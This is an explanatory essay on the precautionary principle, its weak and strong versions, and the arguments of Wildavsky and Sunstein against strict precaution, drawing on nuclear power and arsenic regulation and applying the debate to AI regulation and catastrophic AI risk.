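# Arguments Against Precaution and Their Use in AI Regulation

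## What the precautionary principle says and who argues against it

The precautionary principle is a family of rules that let a government act against a possible harm before scientists have established it, and some versions require the government to act. The principle began in environmental law, and courts and regulators later applied it to medicines, food and public health. For about as long as the principle has existed, critics have argued that strict safety rules can do more harm, in lives as well as money, than the dangers they prevent. They took most of their examples from nuclear power, drugs, chemicals and crops. Opponents of AI safety laws now use the same arguments.

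### Origins

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*. In *The precautionary principle*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Bourguignon (2015) traces it to the preparation of German air-pollution law in the 1970s. Sweden's Environmental Protection Act of 1969 had already taken a similar approach. According to the OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition*, a risk that was not too remote could justify protective measures or a ban under the Act, and authorities did not have to show that the activity would do damage.

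In *Precautionary principle* (2021), the German Environment Agency (Umweltbundesamt) distinguishes precaution from two simpler duties: cleaning up damage that has already happened and preventing damage that is foreseeable with reasonable probability. Precaution applies earlier, when knowledge of the damage or its causes is incomplete but existing findings give cause for concern. The state then needs no proof that the risk is real. Plausible or serious indications are enough, and whoever causes the suspected risk must refute them. Lawmakers choose the response, which can be a duty to supply information or a ban, but it must be proportionate to the concern. In *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle*, O'Riordan and Cameron (1994) considered "foresight planning" too narrow a translation of the German term, because the idea also justified wide state intervention in the economy and in technology.

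The principle gained international recognition with the *General Assembly Resolution on a World Charter for Nature* (1982), which the UN General Assembly passed by 111 votes to 1, with the United States against and 18 states abstaining. Paragraph 11 sets stricter requirements for greater threats. People should avoid activities that are likely to do irreversible damage to nature. If an activity is likely to pose a significant risk, its proponents have to show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage, and the activity should not go ahead if nobody fully understands the possible adverse effects. Activities that may only disturb nature need an assessment first. Read literally, the second rule would block many new activities, since hardly anyone fully understands the effects of something new.

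Later wordings differed in how much evidence they required. In 1987 ministers from North Sea countries accepted that they might have to control the most dangerous substances before there was "absolutely clear scientific evidence" of a causal link. Three years later, as Bourguignon notes, they promised to act against persistent and toxic substances even where no scientific evidence proved a link.

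### Rio and Wingspread: the trigger and the burden of proof

Two texts from the 1990s show the range of versions of the precautionary principle. The first is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), in which states agreed that in the face of "threats of serious or irreversible damage" a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. Under this version, a government cannot cite missing proof as its reason for doing nothing, but it can still refuse a measure that costs too much for what it achieves, and nobody has to prove that anything is safe.

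The second text, which is stricter than Rio, is a consensus statement by 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists. They met for three days in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, at the invitation of the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) and its partners. The statement appears in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). It had no legal force, but both campaigners and critics have treated it as a model of the strict version of the principle. It differs from Rio in two important ways.

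Versions of the precautionary principle differ partly in what level of harm triggers them. The Rio Declaration covers only threats of serious or irreversible damage. The Wingspread Statement calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity "raises threats of harm to human health or the environment", and sets no minimum level of harm.

The other is the burden of proof, which the group placed on the proponent of the activity "rather than the public". The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the tests on a new pesticide are ambiguous. The pesticide goes on sale if the regulator has to show harm, but stays off the market if the manufacturer has to show safety.

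How heavy that burden is depends on what the proponent has to show, and the advocates were inconsistent about this. In its report on the meeting, SEHN wanted those responsible for an activity to vouch for its harmlessness. By March, the test in SEHN's *The Precautionary Principle* (1998) was that a technology is "safe or necessary" and that no better alternative is available. The 1982 Charter had required only that benefits exceed potential damage. A vaccine with rare but serious side effects fails the harmlessness test but could comfortably pass the other two.

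### Weak and strong precaution

The Rio Declaration is the usual example of weak precaution, which holds that lack of certainty is no reason to delay cost-effective protection. The Wingspread Statement leans towards strong precaution, in which possible serious harm from an activity triggers strict controls unless its proponent shows that it is safe. Many other wordings fall between these two versions or outside them. In *Precautions & nature*, the American law professor Cass Sunstein (2008) counted at least twenty definitions and found them incompatible with one another.

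Sunstein is the best-known critic of the strong version, but he accepts the weak one. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (Sunstein, 2002), and again a year later, he described the weak version as sensible. People buy smoke detectors without waiting for a fire, for example, and governments guard against attacks that will probably not happen. He calls weak precaution a truism, but a useful one, because some people do demand certainty before they will pay for protection. In a late-1990s poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

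Bourguignon observes that critics mostly attack the maximal reading of the principle, which keeps regulation in place until someone proves there is no hazard, while defenders mostly defend the minimal one. Much of the dispute is therefore between people who could both accept the Rio Declaration. Official European policy is also weaker than the maximal reading. The European Commission's 2000 guidelines asked that precautionary measures be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review as the science improves. They treated reversing the burden of proof as a possible measure rather than part of the principle's definition.

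Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* divides the principle more finely than weak and strong, using four versions from Richard Stewart, a scholar of environmental law. The AI rules in the table are invented to illustrate each version.

| Stewart's version | What it demands | An imagined AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nonpreclusion | Lack of scientific certainty about a substantial harm must not rule out regulation. | Developers must publish the results of their safety tests, although nobody has proved their models dangerous. |
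| Margin of safety | Regulators keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted adverse effects. | If dangerous abilities first appear at a certain amount of training computation, developers may use only half that amount. |
| Best available technology | Those who carry on an activity with an uncertain potential for substantial harm must use the best available controls, unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk. | Developers must give every large model the strongest known protection against theft and misuse, unless they show that it presents no appreciable risk. |
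| Prohibitory | The state bans such an activity, unless its supporters show that it presents no appreciable risk. | Nobody may train a model beyond a set level of ability until they show that it presents no appreciable risk. |

The nonpreclusion version only rules out one objection to a disclosure law, that the danger is unproven. It does not itself require disclosure or any other measure. In the last two rows, the burden of proof shifts to the developer. A developer who cannot meet it can continue at higher cost under a best-available-technology rule but must stop under a prohibition. The choice between these two rules could decide whether the most advanced models exist at all, because "no appreciable risk" is very hard to show for a system whose abilities are discovered partly by testing.

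Sunstein argues that versions of the precautionary principle differ in how much uncertainty triggers a response and in which tool the regulator uses. He adds his own version, which requires those who expose others to a possible risk to tell them about it, and he interprets the dispute over labeling genetically modified food as a dispute about this requirement. Precautionary AI rules differ in the same ways. A duty to publish test results and a ban on training are both precautionary in some sense, but a good argument against the ban may not apply to the duty.

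Stewart (2002) argues in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty* that strong versions of the precautionary principle are conceptually unsound and would lower social welfare, because uncertainty alone does not justify precaution. He still wants regulators to account for society's aversion to risks of large harm and for the value of learning more before a risky activity goes ahead. That leaves considerable room for delay, provided the delay produces information.

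### Rules before harm, rules after harm, and the cost of waiting

Safety rules also differ in when they apply. Ex ante rules, such as requirements for a licence, test or inspection, apply before an activity goes ahead. Ex post rules apply after harm has occurred, through civil liability or prosecution. The United Nations' Rio Declaration includes both. Principle 17 provides for environmental impact assessments of proposed activities, and Principle 13 provides for states to develop laws on liability and compensation for victims of pollution. A requirement to get approval before releasing an AI model is ex ante, while liability for losses the model causes is ex post, although the prospect of a lawsuit may make the developer more careful beforehand.

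Strong precaution has to work ex ante, because its purpose is to settle whether an activity is safe before it goes ahead. Someone who rejects it may still want the law to apply, with courts handling harms as they arise.

The main objection to ex ante rules is that stopping or delaying an activity deprives people of its benefits, including lives saved. In the familiar example of the "drug lag", long testing before sale protects patients from bad medicines but delays good ones for patients who need them. Sunstein asks whether long or short testing deserves to be called "precautionary".

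Defenders of the principle argue that the costs of failing to act are the ones more often neglected. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a collection of case histories, points out that the costs of prevention are usually tangible, short-term and easy to assign to someone, while the costs of failing to act are diffuse and arrive later. The first clear and credible warning about asbestos dates from 1898. Scientists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Some countries began to restrict them in 1977, but the international agreement to phase them out came only in 1987.

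Both sides have a point because they are counting different things. A company knows exactly what a safety test costs it, but nobody knows which patients would have lived if a drug had arrived two years sooner. Similarly, nobody in 1898 could have named the workers asbestos would kill.

### Catastrophic AI risk

All of these harms left people who could study what had gone wrong. Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. A model that gives bad medical advice or leaks private records can do serious damage, but its makers can find the fault and a court can order compensation. The survivors of mass death might also learn from it. After extinction, nobody would be left to learn, and after a permanent loss of control, people might understand the mistake but could not correct it.

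In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that societies developed their habits and attitudes towards danger by trial and error, through long experience of recurring dangers such as earthquakes, epidemics, wars and industrial accidents. They have no such experience of disasters that would permanently damage the course of civilisation.

### The critics

Four writers supply most of the arguments against precaution now used in debates about AI. The first was the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, he argued that societies become safer by trying things and correcting their mistakes. He expanded the case into a book in 1988. Sunstein has argued since 2002 that strict precaution forbids every choice, including inaction. In 2004 and 2005 the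 philosopher Max More, a transhumanist (someone who wants to use technology to overcome human biological limits), proposed a "proactionary principle" that puts the burden of proof on those who would restrict a technology. Since 2014 Adam Thierer, a free-market policy analyst, has argued for "permissionless innovation", which by default lets people try new technologies without asking first.

The four differ in their politics and in how strongly they oppose precaution. Sunstein is not a libertarian. In 2004 he published a book praising Franklin Roosevelt's "Second Bill of Rights", a list of economic rights that included work, housing and medical care. He later defended special precautions against worst cases in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). Even Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought learning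 from error was usually the better strategy. More and Thierer favor the innovator more firmly by default.

In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) separated troubles that a society can overcome from those "from which we could not recover". They accepted that people would need to anticipate the second kind when the slightest error could spread into catastrophe. But they also warned that possible disasters are potentially limitless, and that a society could exhaust its resources preparing for ones that never happen. AI raises both worries in their most acute form. It also raises the question, which drugs and pesticides mostly did not, of whether arguments made for recoverable harms still hold when a society might not recover from the first error.

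## Wildavsky's case for learning safety by trial and error

Aaron Wildavsky, who died in 1993, was a political scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, known for his work on government budgets, the presidency and risk. He made his argument in "No Risk Is the Highest Risk of All" (*American Scientist*, 1979) and developed it into a general theory in *Searching for Safety* (1988), which Adam Thierer has called the inspiration for his own *Permissionless Innovation*. Wildavsky based the theory on safety rather than liberty or profit. He said in a broadcast interview, Phillips's *Aaron Wildavsky*, that innovation was good for people's health as well as their pocketbooks. This is a factual claim, and if caution saved more lives than experiment, his theory would fail by its own standard.

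### The argument step by step

Wildavsky starts from the idea that people learn much of what they know about safety by using things. First models are rarely reliable, and the people who build and run them find and fix the faults. In his 1979 letter on Three Mile Island, Wildavsky compared this with science, where researchers advance by rejecting hypotheses, and with democracy, where voters throw out failed officials. He also quoted the economist Herbert Simon, who wrote in 1968 that reason can predict some consequences of an action but the world will always be the largest laboratory.

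Wildavsky argued that demanding proof of harmlessness stops the trials that would produce this knowledge. Anyone who wanted to introduce a new process would have to rule out every harm people could imagine, and people can always imagine more. He called such a rule "trial without error" and thought the steam engine would never have passed it. The economist David Pearce had taken the position Wildavsky was attacking, proposing that technologies be kept out of use until someone had solved the problems they would create. Wildavsky added that a rule can do damage without banning anything, because people will run fewer trials if trials cost more.

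Meanwhile the old hazards continue. Wildavsky also argued that the same objects and acts bring both safety and danger, an idea he called the axiom of connectedness. In one of his examples, which appears in CEI's *Risks in the Modern World*, jogging both strains and strengthens the heart. Chlorine in drinking water forms chloroform, a weak carcinogen, but the infections people catch from untreated water are a greater danger. A regulator who removes one danger may therefore remove a protection with it, or push people towards a substitute. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Walter Olson's sympathetic review of the book in Reason, gives several examples of substitution. If the government bans the sweetener cyclamate, people eat more saccharin, and if it blocks nuclear plants, utilities burn more coal. Wildavsky worried that bans on slightly toxic chemicals with long records of use would bring in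 chemicals about which people knew much less, according to Contemporary Thinkers, a website with essays on his work.

Wildavsky concluded that refusing to try a new technology until it is proven safe is itself dangerous, and that it should be judged by its net benefit rather than by the absence of harm.

The argument so far shows that a ban sacrifices some safety, but not that this loss exceeds the harm the ban prevents. For that, Wildavsky turned to history. The sociologist James Short (1990) quotes the key passage in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of *Searching for Safety* and four other books. Wildavsky reasoned that since society "gets safer despite the continuous introduction of new hazards", the benefits of new things must outweigh their dangers. Short thought this went too far. Many "new" hazards are old ones that scientists have only just discovered, often through public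 health monitoring that governments set up in advance of any particular harm. Precaution therefore deserves credit for some of the improvement. The inference is also logically weak, because a good average is compatible with a few terrible trials, and only a society that has survived its trials so far can look back over the record.

Short also doubted that trial without error was common. Wildavsky had told Phillips that it was the standard of American policy for new chemicals. The closest law to it was probably the Delaney Clause, which barred most cancer-causing additives from food. But Short cites Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, who found that this zero-risk approach had proved unworkable and that a working consensus had formed around very strict standards instead. Short thought most policy came out of compromise and negotiation. This weakens Wildavsky's argument as a description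 of regulation in the 1980s, but not as an objection to anyone who does demand proof of safety.

### Anticipation and resilience

Wildavsky sorted safety policies into two broad strategies, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means predicting particular harms and preventing them. Resilience means keeping general resources to absorb and correct harms that nobody foresaw. He associated anticipation with slow, central regulation of trials, and resilience with many people making quick trials of their own.

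Anticipation requires a lot of knowledge. In their article *Risk and Safety*, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky list three things a regulator has to know: the kind of harm to expect, its probability, and an effective remedy. A regulator who is wrong about the kind of harm guards against the wrong thing. One who cannot judge the probability spends money on false alarms, and one without an effective remedy wastes it or makes matters worse.

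Wildavsky thought people were very bad at prediction. He told Phillips that he had asked around and searched the literature for any important development in his lifetime that someone had predicted, such as the computer revolution, nuclear warfare or feminism, and had found none. Nuclear warfare is a doubtful example, because Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that uranium might make extremely powerful bombs possible, six years before the first one exploded. He could do so because physicists had a theory. Short complains more generally that Wildavsky trusted experience with technology and gave too little weight to basic science, even though the lack of good theory may be why predictions fail.

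He also attacked the habit of adding caution at every stage of a calculation. Engineers used to estimate the greatest load a bridge would have to carry and then multiply it once, by ten or a hundred. Risk assessors, he complained, now made a cautious assumption at each of perhaps 200 steps. Because such margins compound, adding 10 per cent at each of 200 steps would make the final figure about 190 million times the best estimate, and nobody reading it could tell how large the danger was.

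Resilience needs much less foresight but a lot of spare capacity, which the Wildavskys list as organisation, knowledge, wealth, energy and communication. AIDS was Aaron Wildavsky's main example. He knew of nobody who had foreseen it, so nobody could have prepared a remedy, but the United States already had an active biotechnology industry that could start work on one. He also had decentralised trials in mind with his "rule of sacrifice", which holds that a whole system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail. The economy adapts when firms go bankrupt, for instance, so he objected to governments rescuing large companies.

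He wrote in the letter that relying on resilience alone would overload people's ability to respond, and that the real choice was about the balance. For energy, he proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous evils and otherwise relying on variety, so that no single failure could cripple the supply. He said he would have wanted to limit nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the industry.

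Short describes a more exact rule from *Searching for Safety*, in which the balance depends on how well people can predict a change and how much they know about how to respond. The table's public health and AIDS examples are Wildavsky's own, though he did not attach them to the scheme. The other two are illustrations.

| | People know what to do | People do not know what to do |
|---|---|---|
| **The change is predictable** | Anticipation. Example: established public health measures. | More resilience, less anticipation. Example: a volcano that will erupt within decades, near a city that nobody knows how to protect. |
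| **The change is unpredictable** | More resilience, less anticipation. Example: house fires, which can start anywhere but which firefighters know how to put out. | Resilience. Example: AIDS when it first appeared. |

Wildavsky favoured resilience in the mixed cases because he thought anticipation based on half the necessary knowledge uses up resources and may do more harm than good. People usually lack both kinds of knowledge about new technologies, so resilience is almost always the better strategy.

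Wildavsky's final rule for choosing between the strategies leaves out how bad the harm would be. Two dangers that are equally hard to predict and remedy call for the same strategy, even if one would close a factory and the other would destroy a country. But a society may be unable to recover from an unpredictable catastrophe with no known remedy, however many general resources it has saved. Wildavsky knew this. His advice on energy singled out the most dangerous evils for prevention, and ten years before the book he and Sanford Weiner had distinguished unrecoverable troubles from the rest. In a review of the book, Martin Katzman of Oak Ridge National Laboratory did consider severity. He thought anticipation worked well for familiar technologies without catastrophic consequences, and that a general capacity to respond might be the better investment for unfamiliar ones. That leaves open what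 to do about a technology that is both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic.

### Safety devices in nuclear plants

Wildavsky tested his ideas on nuclear power, where most people would expect the case for anticipation to be strongest. In *Nuclear Power Regulation* (1987), a shorter version of a chapter of the book, Elizabeth Nichols and Wildavsky ask whether adding safety devices to a reactor makes it safer. They drew on interviews with staff of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American plants. Nichols was then a doctoral candidate in sociology at Berkeley.

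The commission regulated mainly by detailed specification, sometimes down to the number of times a worker should turn a screw. This approach dated from a time when nobody could calculate the safety of a whole plant, so regulators strengthened the parts they could specify. Nichols and Wildavsky argued that the parts interact, and that a device which removes one danger can create another.

Their best example is earthquake protection. To stop pipes from shaking loose, designers fitted more and larger supports, along with "snubbers", which damp vibration and anchor the pipes to the building. One inspector complained that the number of snubbers had grown from four to 4,000 or 5,000. But a reactor's pipes change temperature by hundreds of degrees whenever operators start it up or shut it down, and this puts more stress on tightly bound pipes than on flexible ones. Protecting the pipes against a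 rare earthquake therefore increased the stress of ordinary use. Snubbers can also fail. Workers have to remove them for inspection and may misalign them when putting them back, and in older, cramped plants the extra hardware keeps workers near radiation for longer.

Hydrogen posed a similar problem. If a reactor core overheats, the metal tubes around the fuel react with water and release hydrogen, which can burn or explode and may break the containment building. Filling the containment with nitrogen instead of air keeps the hydrogen from igniting, and NRC staff wanted the Vermont plant to do this whenever it ran at 80 per cent power or more. The utility objected that inspectors would then have to wear heavy breathing apparatus in a hot, cramped space full of projecting equipment, so they would go in less often and might miss a fault that could make the core overheat. For its Sequoyah plant,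 the Tennessee Valley Authority rejected nitrogen and chose igniters that burn off the hydrogen in small amounts before it can build up.

Tests can be harmful too. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster began with a test of whether a turbine could keep supplying power during a blackout, for which the operators had disabled several automatic shutdown and cooling systems. Nichols and Wildavsky put the deaths at 31 or more, with perhaps 200 eventually. In 2005 a group of UN agencies projected up to 4,000 deaths among the people most exposed. Nichols and Wildavsky used Chernobyl as an example of harm done in the name of safety. It also shows that an error in a trial can do lasting damage, since the area around the plant has still not recovered.

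There were also more detailed rules than inspectors could enforce. A section chief responsible for two construction sites with 7,500 workers said he could not have looked at even 1 per cent of what they did. After Three Mile Island, the commission moved staff away from routine inspections, and its representatives told Congress that it had completed only about 30 per cent of the required ones. Nichols and Wildavsky suggest that this may have contributed to a leak at the Indian Point plant in New York in 1982.

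All this is good evidence that safety measures can interfere with one another, but not that American reactors would have been safer with fewer of them. Nichols and Wildavsky conceded that nobody knew how safe the add-a-device policy had left the plants. They wanted fewer detailed specifications and more general performance standards, which would still be regulation. Thomas Wellock's later history, *Safe Enough?*, credits much of the improvement in plant safety to better calculation of risk, though the reviewer in *Book Review*, a LessWrong essay on the book, was not sure how far to believe this. If Wellock is right, regulators solved part of the problem by getting better at anticipation.

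### "Richer is safer"

Wildavsky argued that resilience comes mainly from wealth. In *Richer is Safer*, Wildavsky (1980) observed that between 1870 and 1970 every increase in industrialisation and wealth, except possibly at the highest levels, came with an increase in safety from accident and disease. The following year's version (Wildavsky, 1981) cited figures from the United Kingdom showing that people with lower incomes had higher death rates at every age.

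These correlations alone don't show that wealth improves health. Wildavsky's *Wealthier Is Healthier*, another article from 1980, describes how it might do so without anyone intending it. Cyrus McCormick probably invented his mechanical reaper to raise farm output and profits, but cheaper food also made people better nourished. Machines spared workers the sixteen-hour days that had made them old by thirty. A family with some spare money can pay a babysitter or a plumber, and each such purchase gives it a little protection against whatever goes wrong next. Unlike a safety device, which usually protects against only one danger, spare money also protects against dangers nobody has identified yet.

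If this is right, a safety rule can cause deaths by making people poorer. The Wildavskys quote the lawyer Peter Huber, who calculated that for a 45-year-old man in manufacturing, a 15 per cent rise in income reduces risk about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Olson concluded that a rule costing consumers $50 million for each life it saves probably causes more deaths elsewhere than it prevents, though nobody will ever be able to identify the people who die.

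The correlation does not prove that conclusion. Sick people earn less, so some of the link runs from health to income. Other factors, such as education, may raise both. And even a strong correlation across rich and poor countries does not show what happens when a rule takes a few dollars a year from each of millions of fairly comfortable people. Katzman accepted that wealthier is safer on average but doubted that this always holds at the margin. Relatively poor Utah had a much higher life expectancy than wealthier Nevada, which he attributed to how people lived. Wildavsky acknowledged that health might stop improving above a certain income, and that his claim about spending on medical care could not be proved because nobody can go back and recover lost opportunities. Economists have since tried to measure how many deaths a loss of income causes.

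Anticipation also has a better historical record than Wildavsky allowed. The Wildavskys' own table shows American deaths from typhoid falling from 26.7 per 100,000 people a year in 1900–04 to 7.3 in 1920–24. In those decades cities were filtering and chlorinating their water to prevent a known disease with a known remedy. Wealth helped pay for the waterworks, but cities also had to decide to build them.

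Short also objected on the question of who gains and who loses. Wildavsky compared total benefits with total harms and, by his own account, paid little attention to how they were distributed. People injured by a failed experiment may get nothing from the safety that others later enjoy. Wildavsky came closest to answering this when he argued that expensive caution hurts the poor most, because they need new resources to better themselves. Even if that is true, it does not compensate the people injured by failed experiments.

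Wildavsky disliked what American courts had done with injury law, even though lawsuits are one way to make those who cause errors pay for them. He thought that strict liability, under which a firm pays even if it was not careless, had turned injury law into another form of anticipation, leading doctors to order needless tests and firms to keep products off the market. Katzman found this puzzling because compensation after an accident looks like a model of resilience. Short thought that even after these changes, injury law did too little to deter companies from causing injuries that take years to appear.

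### Goodin's objection and Three Mile Island

The philosopher Robert Goodin argued in "No Moral Nukes" (1980) that trial and error is suitable only under special conditions. People must have good reason to expect any errors to be small, because otherwise learning from them may involve too much harm. They must also be able to recognise errors immediately and correct them. Goodin thought nuclear power met neither condition. The same physical causes make both small and large accidents possible, and the effects of a radiation leak might stay hidden until it was too late to change policy.

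Wildavsky answered in *Searching for Safety* that trial and error is a way of keeping errors small. People take on small dangers to avoid or reduce large ones, and Short quotes him as saying that "one must sample the unknown in small doses" to stay able to cope with surprises. Goodin's conditions face a further difficulty, because showing beforehand that errors will be small requires some of the foresight that, in Wildavsky's view, people do not have. The conditions could therefore become trial without error in practice.

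The reply works where the size of the trial limits the size of the harm. A farmer who tries a new crop on one field risks losing only that field's harvest. The reply does not work for a full-sized reactor, where even the first trial puts the whole core at risk. Goodin's demand is also easier to meet than it may look, because estimating an upper limit on the damage takes much less knowledge than predicting what will go wrong. Engineers can estimate how much radioactive material a core contains and how far it could spread without knowing the probability of an accident.

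In his letter, Wildavsky rejected the widespread view that Three Mile Island had settled the matter against him. He wrote that accidents show that risk is part of life, and that nuclear power should be judged by how dangerous it is compared with other affordable sources of energy. He said that he was not arguing for the industry and expected it to lose out to competitors if it turned out more dangerous at a similar cost. This is a fair defence of judging nuclear power by the same standard as coal or solar. It does not answer Goodin, because we learn little about the worst accident by comparing ordinary costs, and competition removes a dangerous technology only after it has done damage.

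The accident fits Wildavsky's theory rather well, because people learned a good deal from an error that the country could easily survive. According to Nichols and Wildavsky, the commission had prepared for a large pipe break or some other single catastrophic failure, but the accident resulted from a combination of lesser failures that the operators misunderstood. After investigators worked this out, regulators stopped assuming that it was enough to oversee only the "nuclear" parts of a plant. They also required new plants to withstand a hydrogen burn at least as large as the one at Three Mile Island.

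The sociologist Charles Perrow drew a more pessimistic lesson in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which Short uses against Wildavsky. In a tightly coupled system, a failure in one part spreads quickly to others, and the chance and size of an accident may grow in ways nobody can calculate. Backup equipment helps only if it fails independently of what it backs up. Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, and each fails once in 100 attempts. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if a flood disables both once in 1,000 attempts, they fail together about ten times as often as that calculation suggests. A third generator in the same basement would hardly help, because the flood would disable it too.

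Wildavsky accepted the point about independence, and his chapter on nuclear plants is largely about unexpected interactions. He and Perrow agreed on much of the diagnosis, but Perrow concluded that society should abandon nuclear power, while Wildavsky wanted better rules for it. Tight coupling is still a serious problem for the rule of sacrifice, because lessons from a part's failure can improve the system only if the rest of it survives.

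### When people can learn from error

Wildavsky was right that people often discover dangers by using things, and that a demand for proof of harmlessness would stop much of this learning. Goodin's and Perrow's objections limit the cases in which it works. People can rely on trial and error when errors meet four conditions:

- They are survivable. Enough people, wealth and working institutions must remain to repair the damage and do better next time.
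- They are visible, and soon enough to matter. A burst boiler is obvious, but a cancer may appear decades after the exposure that caused it. Very rare failures are a problem too. *Your Book Review*, another essay on Wellock's history, notes that commercial reactors ran for their first fifteen years without a major accident, which left the industry short of the failure data it could have used to anticipate the next one.
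- They are attributable. Investigators must be able to trace the harm to its cause, as they did at Three Mile Island, and someone with the power to change the design or the rules must have a reason to do it.
- They are correctable before the next trial. Regulators could order changes at reactors that were already running, whereas a company that has published the full parameters of an AI model cannot call the copies back.

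## Sunstein's argument that strict precaution forbids every choice

Wildavsky thought strict precaution made people less safe. Sunstein objected instead that strict precaution, applied consistently, gives no guidance on what to do. He made this argument in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) and again in his book *Laws of Fear* (2005), where he called the principle incoherent.

Sunstein was attacking only the strong version, which he took to apply even if the evidence is speculative and the regulation is expensive. To avoid attacking something absurd, he added that the risk must have some scientific plausibility, but he set that bar very low. The argument then has four steps:

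1. Strong precaution forbids any step that carries a plausible possibility of serious harm, unless someone first shows that the step is safe.
2. In most real disputes, restricting the activity carries such a possibility, and so does leaving it alone.
3. Nobody can show that either course is safe.
4. Strong precaution therefore forbids restriction, inaction and everything in between, and a rule that forbids every option cannot help anyone choose.

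The argument depends mostly on step 2, which is a factual claim. Some people fear that genetically modified crops will do serious ecological damage, while others expect them to save lives in poor countries by making food cheaper and more nutritious. Ground-level ozone seems to cause a range of illnesses and some deaths, but there is also evidence that it reduces cataracts and skin cancer. Since strong precaution does not require proof, it must give unproven benefits as much weight as unproven harms.

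Sunstein's argument differs from the familiar complaint that precaution costs too much. He found some version of that complaint convincing but thought it overlooked that poverty is a serious harm too, so a precautionary government ought to guard against spending on remote dangers if it would impoverish the country. A regulator can answer the complaint about cost by showing that the danger is larger than critics think. This does not answer the charge that the strong version of the principle is empty, because that version never compares the sizes of dangers. But the charge doesn't support having no rule at all, since the principle forbids inaction just as firmly.

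Sunstein therefore refused to replace precaution with Wildavsky's resilience. He wrote that some ecosystems and societies absorb shocks well and others do not, and that everything depends on the facts. He saw resilience as a rule of thumb that favours inaction and would often work but sometimes lead to deadly mistakes.

### Arsenic in drinking water

In 2001 the new Bush administration had to decide what to do about a Clinton-era rule that cut the legal limit for arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. The stricter limit would cost over $200 million a year. Scientists disagreed about how dangerous low doses are, and Sunstein estimated that the rule would save between 5 and 112 lives a year. Each life saved would cost between about $1.8 million and $40 million.

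A regulator who looks only at the arsenic will notice the 112 deaths and tighten the limit. But the tighter limit has risks of its own, including one from its cost. Following Wildavsky's idea that richer is safer, economists have tried to estimate how much regulatory spending it takes to cause one death by making people poorer. Sunstein cited estimates of roughly $7 million, $15 million and $50 million. At those rates, a $200 million rule would cause about 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year. If these deaths are subtracted from the lives the arsenic rule could save, its net effect ranges from 108 lives saved a year to 24 lost. Sunstein did not endorse any of the estimates, and he noted that researchers dispute both the effect and how it works, but the paralysis argument only requires the estimates to be plausible.

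The rule could also lead some people to drink worse water. Christine Todd Whitman, who ran the Environmental Protection Agency, said in a television interview that arsenic occurs naturally at 700 parts per billion or more in parts of the West and Midwest. In some places, she said, the cost of removing it had forced water companies to close, and people had dug private wells with even more arsenic in them. If harm rises in proportion to the dose, as her agency assumed, a household that switches from a supply at 50 parts per billion to a well at 700 takes on about as much extra risk as sixteen households avoid when their supply improves from 50 to 10. Whitman did not say how many people had switched to private wells, and that number could determine whether the rule reduces harm overall.

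The $200 million is a lost benefit because people would have spent it on other things, some of which would have kept them alive. The private wells are a substitute risk, a hazard that the rule creates or increases. Governments can often deal with a substitute risk by regulating the substitute, in this case by testing the wells or helping small suppliers pay for treatment. They cannot recover a lost benefit that way, so they have to make the rule cheaper or narrower, or accept the loss.

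Asbestos is a plainer case of substitution. In 1989 the EPA banned most products that contained it, as strong precaution would seem to demand. Two years later a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban, noting, among other things, that many likely substitutes were known to cause cancer. That is a good reason to examine the substitutes, but not by itself a reason to keep asbestos, which might still be worse. In the arsenic dispute, by contrast, the Bush administration kept the limit of 10 parts per billion.

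### Why the principle seems to give guidance

Many campaigners and officials think strong precaution can guide their decisions, even though, by Sunstein's argument, it forbids every choice. He says this is because they look at one danger and overlook the others. He used psychology and behavioural economics to describe five habits of mind that determine which danger they see.

One is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. In experiments, people who had received a coffee mug or a chocolate bar valued it far more than people who had not. A new hazard looks like a loss, whereas a medicine that never arrives looks like only a missed gain, so the hazard gets most of the attention.

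Many people also believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human interference. They tend to think natural chemicals are safer than synthetic ones, but in one survey 85 per cent of toxicologists rejected this generalisation. Sunstein also cited an estimate that radiation causes 1,265 cancer deaths a year in England, only 25 of them from man-made sources.

The availability heuristic is the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Sales of earthquake insurance, for example, rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade. The danger of arsenic comes to mind easily because it is well known as a poison and appears in the title of a famous film. It takes more thought to see that strict rules for nuclear plants might lead a country to burn more coal.

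Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome is but hardly to how likely it is. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, people said how much they would pay to avoid either a $20 penalty or a painful but harmless electric shock. When the chance was 99 per cent rather than 1 per cent, the median answer rose from $1 to $18 for the penalty, but only from $7 to $10 for the shock. Sunstein similarly found that a tenfold difference in the risk of dying from cancer caused by arsenic had less effect on what people would pay to reduce that risk when he described the cancer vividly.

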